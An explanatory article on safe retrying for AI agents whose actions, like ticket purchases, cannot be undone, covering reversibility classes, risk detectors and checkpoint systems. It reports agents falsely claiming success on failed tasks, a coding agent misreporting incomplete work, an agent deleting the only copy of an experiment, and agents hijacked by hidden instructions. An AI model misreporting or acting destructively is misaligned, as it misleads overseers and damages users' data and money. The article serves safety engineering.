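# Safe trial and error for AI agents whose actions cannot be undone

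## What trial and error means for an agent, and when it does harm

An AI agent is a language model that operates a website or a program on someone's behalf. It observes the screen or the program's output, chooses an action such as a click or a database query, sees the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. People use agents to book travel, handle refunds, fix software and fill in forms. Agents often do better when they can try more than once, and researchers have developed many methods for this. Most rely on a reset, which returns the system to its starting state after each try. An airline's booking system has no reset, so if a failed attempt bought a ticket, the customer still owns it.

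Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for letting Claude models control a desktop, describes the loop. The developer's application sends the model a task, and the model outputs a request for one or more actions, such as a left click at certain coordinates. The application performs the actions on a machine the developer controls and sends back the results, usually with a screenshot. This repeats until the model outputs a plain text answer instead of another request. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop in five steps.

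The model proposes each action, and the application carries it out. Until then, the proposal is a candidate action, and the operator can still stop it, for example to prevent a purchase. This chance is easy to miss because Claude may return several actions in one response (click, type, take a screenshot). Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action in the batch.

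### What the agent sees and what the server holds

A screenshot shows only part of what an action changed. The orders, the payments and the seat inventory sit in the server's databases, where the agent usually cannot look. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, write this down as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information:

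$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim \Omega(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

The action $a_t$ moves the hidden state from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives only the observation $o_{t+1}$. In a company workspace, for example, the hidden state may include millions of files, along with service configurations and logs, while the observation might be a one-line success message.

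Two hidden states can produce the same screen. Suppose an agent buying a ticket clicks "Pay" and the page times out. The server may have charged the card before the connection dropped, or it may never have received the request. The agent sees the same error page either way, so it can't tell from the page whether clicking again would buy a second ticket.

### Repeating, backtracking and sampling

"Trial and error" covers three procedures, and they differ a good deal in how much of the trying happens on the real system.

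An operator can have an agent attempt a task several times, in sequence or in parallel, running each attempt from start to finish (papers call such a run a "trajectory" or "rollout"). A verifier, which is a test, program or model that judges whether an attempt succeeded, then picks one. The agent has to finish an attempt before the verifier can judge it, so on a live site each attempt carries out every action, including the final purchase. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, call the approach less practical because it makes destructive actions harder to prevent. Parallel attempts also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues give the example of one attempt deleting a record that the others still need to read.

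Backtracking happens inside a single attempt. The agent goes a few steps down one path, decides it looks poor, returns to an earlier state and tries something else. Koh and colleagues built a search of this kind, and it raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from 18.9% to 26.4% on 910 tasks. The search carried out the actions it explored, but the tasks used replicas of shopping, forum and classifieds sites, so the real sites were unaffected. To go back, the search reset the site and replayed the steps to the state it wanted, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, could compare their method with this search only on the replicas, because they could not reset the real websites in their other two tests. *WebOperator* (2025) rehearses the way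 back in a parallel browser tab, which protects the page the agent is working in, but both tabs still connect to the same server.

Sampling candidate actions is the least harmful of the three. At each step the model proposes several actions and the application carries out only one, so the discarded proposals use nothing but computation. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, grouped equivalent proposals and carried out the most common action. Going from one proposal to ten raised success from 38.8% to 43.2% on one set of web tasks but lowered it from 22.6% to 17.9% on another. The chosen action still has real effects, so if eight of ten proposals would buy the wrong flight, the agent will buy it.

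All of this takes place at run time, while the agent works on somebody's actual task, rather than in training. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by what they change. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and the effect carries over to later problems, while search at run time looks for a solution to one problem and leaves the parameters alone. An agent that buys a thousand wrong tickets in a practice copy during training uses up some computing time and may buy better afterwards. But if it buys one wrong ticket during a live retry, it has spent the customer's money, and the model doesn't improve unless the operator keeps the record and trains on it.

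### A $200 ticket

*Web Agents with World Models* gives "repeatedly buying a non-refundable flight ticket" as an example of what current web agents get wrong. Some made-up numbers show what is at stake. An agent must buy a particular $200 ticket. Every attempt ends in a purchase, which is right with probability $p = 0.8$ and otherwise has, say, the wrong date. The airline refunds nothing. (If it refunded the fare less a fee, the fee would replace the $200 in everything that follows.)

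Take the practice copy first. Three independent attempts all fail with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%. For $k$ attempts it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Now suppose that a perfect verifier picks out the successful attempt and that the live site behaves exactly like the copy. The operator repeats that attempt on the live site and commits, which makes the purchase final. In the other 0.8% of cases, the verifier finds no successful attempt, and the operator can give up without buying anything. Both assumptions are generous. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, call pass@k an idealized upper bound because the agents they tested often failed to identify their own correct attempts.

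On the live site, the agent buys a ticket, checks it, and buys another if it was wrong. Let $W$ be the average number of wrong purchases per task. With probability $1-p$ the agent wastes one ticket and is back where it started, so $W = (1-p)(1+W)$, which gives

$$W = \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.25$$

That is an average loss of $50 per task, on top of the $200 for the ticket the customer wanted. Most customers (80%) lose nothing, but 16% pay for one wrong ticket, 3.2% for two, and 0.8% for three or more. The average loss falls from $200 when $p$ is 0.5 to about $10.50 when $p$ is 0.95.

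The comparison is fairer if the live agent can make at most three purchases. It then reaches the same 99.2% as the practice copy and wastes $0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 0.248$ tickets, or $49.60, on average. The copy saves that amount per task, before the cost of building it. Most of the loss comes from the first purchase on the live site, which has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so an agent allowed only one live attempt still loses $40 on average. Banning retries would therefore save less than $10 a task and leave one customer in five without the right ticket.

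Running the three attempts in parallel on the live site would be much worse. The agent would always buy three tickets, for $600 in total, of which the customer could use at most one. On average, it would waste about $402.

### When the next attempt fails the same way

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and that $p$ is the same for every task. A benchmark score of 80% doesn't guarantee either. One agent might have a 0.8 chance of getting each booking right, while another always gets the same 80% of bookings right and the other 20% wrong. With one run per task, their scores look the same. If each task allows up to three live purchases, the second agent still succeeds on only 80% of tasks and wastes an average of 0.6 tickets ($120) per task. Without a cap, it never stops buying on the fifth of tasks it always gets wrong.

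Real agents fall somewhere in between, and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured where. They ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with automated tests. For a task with $c$ successes in $m$ recorded runs, they estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ runs drawn from the $m$ include a success, and then average over tasks. (Five successes in ten runs give $1 - 10/120$, or 91.7%, for $k = 3$.) The model Devstral-2 went from 63.5% with one attempt to 76.2% with five. Had every task carried the same independent odds, five attempts would have reached about 99%. DeepSWE-preview went from 34.4% to 52.9%, where the simple formula predicts about 88%. Retrying helped both, but by much less than the average success rate would suggest. *Mode-Conditioning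 Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) states the formula for one input at a time, and on some inputs $p$ is so small that no practical number of attempts will do.

Repeated attempts often fail because the agent has misunderstood the request. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on the same 50 coding tasks. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, and on 19 of the 50 tasks all five fixes failed. For almost every task, either all five runs solved it or none did. Mehta also reports that the failed fixes for a task closely resembled one another, but only in comparison with fixes for unrelated tasks, which would be expected to differ more anyway. More tellingly, asking GPT-5 to state its understanding of the bug before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%. Newer models presumably misread fewer requests, but when they do misread one, a new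 attempt starts from the same wording and may repeat the mistake.

On a Wednesday, a customer asks a travel agent AI for a flight "next Friday", meaning the Friday of the following week. If the AI takes this to mean the day after tomorrow, it is likely to make the same mistake on its second and third attempts. It could find out the right date by asking the customer, but not by spending another $200 on another attempt.

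Even a good agent can repeat its mistakes when it tries again. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models answered 200 research questions ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 81.5% of the time, close to the ticket agent's 80%. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised this only to 82.2%. It would have reached about 91% if every run had the same independent chance of being right on every question. About 61% of Claude's errors fell on questions where it behaved almost identically from run to run, compared with 25% for the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. In the study, no run could affect the next. On a live site, a wrong purchase may use up the last cheap seat or the card's limit, making the second attempt harder than the first.

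### When nobody notices the error

The live agent in the example buys again because it sees that the ticket is wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim success when the records show failure, as when an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Among failed runs in simulated customer service, the agent claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. The share was only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. This is a strong hint that an outside check matters, but it comes from only one such environment. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in email, payment and shopping apps, the share was 75.8%, though that figure comes from older models and counts only runs that explicitly reported success or failure.

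Suppose 45% of wrong purchases go unnoticed, borrowing the airline figure as a rough stand-in. The agent retries only when it notices, with probability $d = 0.55$, and average wrong purchases become

$$\frac{1-p}{1-(1-p)d} = \frac{0.2}{0.89} \approx 0.225$$

The average loss drops from $50 to about $45, but about 10% of customers now end up with a wrong ticket and are told that all is well. An operator who tracked only repeat purchases would see an improvement even though the service had become worse.

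Longer tasks have the same problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Passing tests doesn't prove that the work is complete, either. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent working on a database migration passed two tests and reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the required indexes under certain conditions.

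Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes acts as if an action had worked without checking, and suggests a prompt telling it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result. A screenshot should catch a wrong date on a confirmation page, but finding a charge behind a page that timed out requires querying the order record. The suggested prompt also tells Claude to try again if the step failed. That is sensible for a dropdown menu, but retrying a payment that only appeared to fail could buy a second ticket.

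A run can reach its goal and still do damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it found. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A verifier that checks only whether the project builds would also pass that attempt in a practice copy, and the operator would then repeat it on the real machine. The "perfect checking" behind the 99.2% therefore has to cover everything an attempt changes, including things not mentioned in the task.

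## Telling which actions can be undone

Most of what a booking agent does on an airline's site is harmless. It searches, sorts and reads, and a mistake wastes a few seconds. If the operator can tell in advance which few actions can't be undone, the agent can try the others freely.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by what it takes to undo them. A read-only action, such as fetching a web page, leaves nothing to undo. A reversible action $a$ has an exact inverse $a^{-1}$, so that carrying out one and then the other leaves the world as it was:

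$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

A reversible action has an inverse. For example, an agent that creates a file can delete it again. A compensable action has no inverse, but a second action can bring about an acceptable state with some loss, as when a customer cancels a ticket for a fee. An action is irreversible if nothing compensates for it or if the loss from compensating would be too great. Settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data are both irreversible.

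Zhai and colleagues call read-only actions "idempotent", but the word usually means that carrying out an action twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Their own formula has this usual meaning: $\text{exec}(a) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{exec}(a)$. Reading a page fits, but so does setting a flag, which they list as reversible, and so does cancelling a particular booking, since a second cancellation has no further effect. If a page times out, an agent that knows a click is idempotent can click again without changing the result, but it still doesn't know whether the click can be undone.

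They also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that are read-only or reversible, and use it to calculate a minimum number of irreversible actions per run. The calculation is valid only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. With one search tool and one payment tool the ratio is 0.5, but an agent that searches 19 times and pays once takes an irreversible action in only 5% of its steps. An operator learns more by checking the worst each tool can do.

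### Time, amount and who holds the undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for an exact undo. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

A ticket purchase fails the third condition immediately, because the airline and the card company have both acted on it. At best it is compensable, at a cost that depends on the airline's terms. Suppose the $200 ticket comes with free cancellation for 24 hours and a $60 cancellation fee after that. If the agent buys the wrong ticket and cancels on the first day, it gets a full refund after a wait. If it cancels later but before departure, it loses $60, and once the plane has left, it loses the full $200. On a $50 ticket, the same fee would exceed the fare, so the purchase becomes irreversible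 after a day.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is allowed to undo it. If the airline accepts cancellations only by phone from the cardholder, the customer can undo the purchase but the agent can't. Waghmare and Sufi have a fifth class, "hard to recover", for actions that need a person or an outside process to put right. An operator who prefers four classes can treat these as irreversible for the agent.

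The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any message meant for outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The classification should probably depend on the email's content, since a correction can fix a wrong departure time but can't undo the leak of a passport number.

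| Action | Class | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Read-only | The search sends private data to the site |
| Put a ticket in the basket | Exactly reversible | The site holds the seat, which turns other buyers away |
| Type a passenger's name without submitting it | Exactly reversible | The page sends text to the server as the agent types |
| Pay, with free cancellation for 24 hours | Compensable at almost no cost | The 24 hours run out |
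| Pay, with a $60 cancellation fee | Compensable for $60 | The fare is $60 or less, or the plane has left |
| Pay for a non-refundable ticket | Irreversible | The airline lets the customer transfer the ticket |
| Cancel a ticket the customer already holds | Compensable at today's fare | The flight sells out |
| Email the itinerary to a client | Irreversible | Only a detail was wrong, and a correction will do |

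Even an undo that works can erase changes that others made after the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved original. This erased the second writer's work in all four variants they tried. Merging the versions to remove only the agent's edit preserved the second writer's work. Dropping a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since.

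A tool's name isn't enough to tell whether its action can be undone, either. Closing a browser tab, for example, can be harmless or destroy unsaved writing, depending on the browser and the type of text field. In tests, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box when a closed tab was reopened, but the tested version of Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

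This makes it hard to label tools once and for all. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They labelled 333 read-only, and 115 of the other 203 irreversible. When one of them reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the draft for only 75, and most of the others were stricter. The protocol also lets toolmakers attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", though none for "compensable". Of 481 tools with usable hints, the hints put 118 in a different class from the draft. For 20 of them, an operator relying on the hints would have let the agent act without the approval the draft labels required. Nobody knows which labels are right, so an operator should check the ones that matter by trying to undo the action.

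### Looking at the button, then at the request

On an unfamiliar website there is no list of tools to label, only a page full of buttons and links. *WebOperator* describes two quick checks for what it calls destructive actions, meaning those that change stored data on the server or in the browser. The first check runs before the action and follows fixed rules:

1. If the user has not logged in, it flags nothing.
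2. If the agent wants to click on something other than a button, such as a link, it does not flag the click.
3. It also passes buttons with labels like "back", "search", "refresh" or "export", disabled buttons, and buttons that open a pop-up.
4. It flags every other button click.
5. It flags filling in a field and pressing Enter, and passes everything else.

The rules take little compute because they need no extra call to a model, but they have obvious gaps. The first step misses guest checkouts, and the second misses a "Confirm booking" control if the site's developers built it as a link.

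The second check runs after the action and examines the requests the browser sent. Browsers normally use GET to fetch a page, and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE to submit or change something. The check confirms the action as destructive if it triggered any of the last four. On replicas of shopping, forum and software-development sites, it confirmed only about 37% of the actions the first check had flagged.

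That suggests many false alarms, and the true share of flagged actions that were irreversible is probably well below 37%. Putting a ticket in the basket usually sends a POST request and changes stored data, but the agent can take the ticket out again. Some sites even use POST for searches. The 37% figure also doesn't measure how many irreversible actions the first check missed.

The second check also comes too late to prevent harm. By the time it finds a POST request, the airline's server may already have charged the card. *WebOperator* still uses the check to stop the agent from going back to pages that no longer match the server's state. To prevent the purchase, the operator would have to make the browser hold such requests until something approved them. If the browser went by request type alone, it would hold a request to add something to the basket as well as the payment.

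GET requests can also do harm. A link in an email may cancel a booking with one click, and a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which hidden instructions had hijacked an agent. A rule that flagged only writes caught the responsible action in 18. A stricter rule, which also treated fetching a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read any data, caught all 29. It would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs.

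### Asking a model about the risk

A model can read the whole page and judge what a button will do. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collects 4,939 actions on 193 real websites, which trained annotators labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. A detector predicts the label from the page, the candidate action and the label definitions. The high-risk class covers "significant or irreversible consequences", so it mixes severity with reversibility. For example, scheduling a test drive counts as high-risk, although the customer can usually cancel it.

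Given only instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught between 38% and 59% of high-risk actions, depending on the test set and on whether it received a screenshot or text. A much smaller model that Zheng and colleagues trained on their labels caught 90% on new websites of familiar kinds, but 67% on social and entertainment sites, which were left out of the training data.

They report no false-alarm rate but describe typical false alarms. Models flagged the steps of filling in a passport application, although nothing happens until the agent clicks "Submit". They also flagged a "Checkout" button that only led to the next page. These are the steps an agent most needs to take freely to find out what a purchase would cost.

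*OSGuard* (2026) tested detectors on unsafe actions in desktop software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48% of them, and 23% of its alerts were false. A specialised detector called DeAction had a lower rate of false alerts (18%) but caught only 21% of unsafe actions. Newer models would presumably do better on both benchmarks. But neither benchmark measures how well a model recognises irreversible actions, which are not the same as unsafe ones.

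### Checking the purchase instead of the button

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) relies on a person rather than a model to list the dangerous actions, such as "Buy Now" in a simulated shop. When the agent is about to take one, the paper's system, InferAct, uses a model to work out from the agent's clicks what it seems to be buying. InferAct then uses a second prompt to check whether that purchase would satisfy the customer's request, and alerts the customer if it would not.

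In the shop, the agent was about to make 182 wrong purchases and 90 correct ones. The published scores for the version of the check using GPT-4 Turbo imply that it caught 142 of the wrong purchases and missed 40, but also flagged 58 of the correct ones. Of the purchases it let through, 56% were wrong, compared with 67% without any check. The models are old, and the agent performed poorly. The test also assumed that requests were unambiguous, so it doesn't show whether the check would catch an agent that misunderstood an ambiguous phrase such as "next Friday".

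### Searching for a declared way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use no model for the check at all. A person writes down, for every tool that changes something, how it relates to the others. There are five kinds of relation:

- one tool exactly reverses another;
- a change is reversible while some condition holds;
- one tool partly compensates for another, with a named loss;
- a tool uses up something for good;
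- a tool has an effect outside the system.

Before the agent calls a tool, the program searches these declarations for a way to undo or compensate for the call and checks any conditions against the current records. For example, rebooking a cancelled flight counts as compensation because the airline issues a new reservation number.

Each step on the route back gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores $w$, the author's confidence in the declaration. Compensation scores $w(1 - \ell)$, where $\ell$ is a weight for the loss, and the last two relations score zero. The route's score is the lowest score among its steps, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, with $w = 0.95$, a loss weight of 0.1 gives 0.855 and the call goes ahead, while a loss weight of 0.2 gives 0.76 and the program blocks it.

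Kang and colleagues tested this with six agents on simulated airline, retail and telecom service desks. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and service desk. On airline tasks, the four weaker agents gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, the program often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for. It blocked 1,745 calls in total, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, so its misses and false alarms are unknown.

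One of their tests raises doubts about the search itself. In the strictest setting of the rules, only exact inverses counted as a way back. The airline tools have none, so the program refused almost every change. One small model's score still rose by 0.087 points, about as much as with the full rules (0.080). A weak agent that changes nothing avoids making wrong changes, so the airline gains may come from refusing in general, which is little help to customers who want to buy a ticket.

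The declarations let an operator see why the program refused an action and correct any mistake. But if their author forgets to declare that a tool also sends an email, the program may approve the tool's use because of another relation.

### What a miss costs against a false alarm

Suppose a person spends $2 worth of time checking each alert and always notices a wrong ticket. The agent from the earlier example gets one in five non-refundable $200 purchases wrong. Each non-refundable purchase that a detector fails to flag therefore costs an average of $0.2 \times \$200 = \$40$, as much as 20 false alarms.

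If the detector that Zheng and colleagues trained catches purchases as often as other high-risk actions, it would miss about 10 out of 100 purchases on familiar kinds of site, for an expected loss of about $390. On unfamiliar kinds, it would miss about 33, for an expected loss of about $1,330. The operator could pay for about 470 extra false alarms with the $940 difference.

InferAct is designed to detect wrong purchases, so each one it misses costs the full $200. At the rates from the simulated shop, it would miss 4.4 of the 20 wrong purchases in every 100, for a loss of about $880. It would also raise about 67 alerts, 52 of them false, which would cost $134 to check. Having a person check all 100 purchases would cost $200, or $66 more, but on these assumptions would prevent the $880 loss.

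The comparison changes if the airline allows free cancellation, since a miss then costs very little, or if people stop reading alerts because there are too many. Waghmare and Sufi estimate that asking before every write would have interrupted ordinary recorded runs about 1.6 times each, and asking only before high-severity actions about 0.9 times. When to ask is a separate decision, but for an agent that buys one ticket per task, listing the payment button by hand is safer than relying on any of these detectors. Detectors are more useful on sites whose buttons nobody has listed. On those sites, Waghmare and Sufi treat any unrecognised action as irreversible, because at these prices wrongly treating an action as irreversible costs less than wrongly treating it as reversible.

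## Making copies and checkpoints an agent can return to

If an operator saves the state of the whole machine before an agent deletes a file, the operator can restore that file. Checkpoints like this make many otherwise irreversible actions reversible on systems the operator controls, so the agent can try things there that it should never try on a live site. This works only if the checkpoint includes everything the agent changed.

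### What Git leaves behind

Suppose an airline's developers ask an agent to fix the refund code on their booking site. The agent works on a development machine with a test database. It edits a source file, installs a package, starts the web server and adds a "refund fee" column to the database. The tests fail, and the agent tries to start again.

Git, which most developers use to record versions of their code, can restore the source file, but the server still has the new code in memory, and the package and the database column remain. The agent's context (the text the model receives at each step, including its earlier actions and their results) also still contains the record of adding the column.

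| Part of the state | In the example | After a Git reset | What a full reset needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files Git tracks | The refund code | Restored | A copy of the files |
| Other files | The installed package | Usually unchanged | A snapshot of the whole file system |
| Processes and memory | The running server | Unchanged | A saved image of the memory, or a restart |
| Databases | The new column | Unchanged | A consistent database snapshot or backup |
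| The agent's context | "Column added" | Unchanged | The context from the same moment |

The second attempt may fail because the column already exists, or pass only because the old package is still installed. Either way, the result is weak evidence of whether the new fix works.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that two widely used coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset their repositories with Git, which restores files but not the memory of running processes. Without a saved image of that memory, the agent has to restart and repeat every earlier action. In the paper's tests this took 14.2 seconds per restore on average, and copying files accounted for only 4% of that time. Restoring only the memory is no better, because the restored process then works with files that have changed since the memory was saved.

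Saving individual files as the agent edits them also misses some changes. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that the snapshots in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not cover changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package. Copying a database's files while its server is running can produce an inconsistent copy, because the server holds some of the data in memory. If the database runs on another machine, a snapshot of the agent's machine misses it.

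### Copying only what changes

Copying a whole machine at every step is slow, and most of the copying is unnecessary. When Dong and colleagues recorded agents searching for bug fixes, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file system.

Copy-on-write duplicates only the parts that change. Two people can share a 1,000-page manual as long as both only read it. When one of them wants to change page 40, she photocopies that page and writes on the photocopy. Each of them now has a complete manual, but together they use only 1,001 pages.

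Computers do the same with memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that clones a running container, which is a set of programs and files that runs separately from the rest of the machine. At first the clone shares all its memory with the original, and the system marks every page read-only. When either one tries to write to a page, the processor raises a fault. The system then copies that page (4 kilobytes) and lets the write go ahead on the copy.

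Dong and colleagues' system, DeltaBox, applies the idea to files by stacking them in layers. At a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it to collect later changes. To roll back, it switches to the saved stack and adds a new empty layer. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process at each checkpoint and rolls back by starting a new process from that copy. It saves both files and memory between actions, when no file is half-written, so the two match.

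The first three rows below give typical ranges from the paper, and the last three give averages Dong and colleagues measured on the same bug-fixing searches.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (a second working copy) | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Docker container, saved and restarted | Files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | Memory | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
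| CubeSandbox | Files and memory | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | Files and memory | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Files and memory | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

The time saved by faster checkpoints depends on how often the agent goes back. The searches averaged 26 checkpoints and 28 restores each, which would add about 40 seconds per search at E2B's speeds. Restarting and repeating the earlier actions instead of restoring a checkpoint would add more than six minutes. DeltaBox adds about a twentieth of a second because it makes its checkpoints while the model is generating its next action. An agent that rolls back only once per task would hardly benefit. These tests replayed recorded searches, so they show that DeltaBox saves time but don't show whether it helps agents solve more tasks.

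DeltaBox checkpoints only the files in the task's repository, so a package installed elsewhere on the machine would survive a rollback. Its frozen processes also take up memory, and memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when nothing limited it. One remedy is to skip the checkpoint after commands listed as read-only, and to rerun those commands if the search returns to that point. All other commands get a full checkpoint.

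TimeTravelContainer suits large programs that are slow to start, and it needs no administrator rights. Guo and colleagues tested it on a chip-design program that used 5 GB of memory. Saving the program's state, launching a second copy and loading the state took 86.5 seconds, while cloning the running container took 1.03 seconds. Six copies used 7.5 GB of memory instead of 25.1 GB, and 12.2 GB instead of 27.9 GB after each had done some work. The faster cloning would not have shortened that agent's whole run by much, because the design program spends minutes on each routing step. With a different tool that was slow to load, ten rounds of checks on a large design fell from 23.7 hours to 2.5 hours.

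### Branch, commit and abort

With cheap copies, several agents can work on the refund code at once, but someone has to decide whose changes to keep. Wang and Zheng propose a fixed procedure:

1. The system freezes the original directory and creates a branch of it for each attempt.
2. Each agent works in its own branch and cannot see the others.
3. An agent that succeeds commits, which copies its changes into the original directory. An agent that fails aborts, and the system discards its changes.
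4. The first commit wins, and the system invalidates all the other branches.

The last rule avoids having to merge conflicting edits, but it also makes the system keep the first fix that passes the tests, even if a slower agent would have found a better one. Wang and Zheng's software library can instead run all the attempts and commit the one with the highest score. In either case, "commit" only means copying files into the original directory, so nothing final has happened yet if that directory belongs to a practice copy.

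The BranchFS file system creates a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the directory holds 100 files or 10,000. A commit takes about 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte.

BranchFS does not isolate running programs. Wang and Zheng designed an addition to Linux that would also separate the branches' processes and stop those in branches that are not kept, but they had not built it. BranchFS also does not isolate files reached through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) if the link gives a full path to somewhere outside the branch. An agent that writes through such a link changes the original file.

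### What the agent should remember

Unlike restoring files, restoring the agent's context requires deciding what it should remember from after the checkpoint. If the airline's agent forgets everything, it may repeat its mistake, but if it remembers everything, it may rely on a database column that no longer exists.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system restores the files and the context, then adds the note to the context.

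They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. Whenever the agent submitted its work, it learned the first item that was still failing. They also removed each part of the method in turn, using the model GPT-5.4 throughout:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without going back | 62.2% |
| Restore files and context, keep the note | 87.8% |
| Restore files and context, no note | 51.2% |
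| Restore files only, keep the note | 65.9% |
| Restore context only, keep the note | 43.9% |

Restoring only the context did much worse than never going back. The agent then reads a history in which it has not yet edited the files, although they still contain its edits. Going back without a note also did worse than continuing.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a program for astronomical images and produce a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. With a wrong setting, the catalogue step overwrote those files. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. Another agent restarted from the beginning 26 times, which restored the files but discarded the finished repairs each time. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the catalogue step and completed the task.

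Zhuang and colleagues also retried 50 failed runs, each from the same point. Agents that could only continue succeeded on four of them, and agents that could go back succeeded on 15.

These tasks suit the method because many involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, and because a reliable check shows when the agent has failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more general set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

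Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, are more specific about what the agent should keep. Their method takes the agent from step $t$ back to an earlier step $r$:

$$(s_t, h_t, \mathcal{M}) \rightarrow (s_r, h_r, \mathcal{M}^+)$$

The state of the environment $s$ and the history of the current attempt $h$ both return to step $r$. The memory $\mathcal{M}$ does not go back, and the system updates it with lessons from the abandoned steps. It has four parts, shown here for the refund task:

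- the task itself ("fix the refund code");
- facts about the environment ("the reports page reads database columns by position");
- what earlier attempts achieved, recorded as history ("the first attempt passed the rounding tests");
- why the last attempt failed, and under what conditions ("adding a column before the existing ones broke the reports page").

The memory has no place for the current state, so it should not include facts such as "the refund fee column exists". The agent learns the current state from the restored history. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback undid, the agent should check it again before relying on it.

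The same model, given a second prompt, decides when to go back. It reviews the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the agent requests it. If the attempt looks hopeless, the model looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

Yu and colleagues tested rolling back and keeping lessons, separately and together, on simulated science experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3. A plain agent succeeded on 67.9% of tasks. Keeping lessons alone raised this to 70.5%, and rolling back alone raised it to 69.4%. Doing both raised it to 76.8%, a gain of about nine points, compared with about four for the two separate gains added together. The reviews and notes required about ten extra model calls per task.

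The method had the highest success rate in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three benchmarks. The exception was on GAIA, a set of research questions, where one model scored 50.7% with the method and 52.6% with Reflexion, an older method that relies on written lessons. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit of 24 steps, which left little room for another try. There may also be little to undo on GAIA, because answering research questions mostly means looking things up.

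### What a rollback cannot reach

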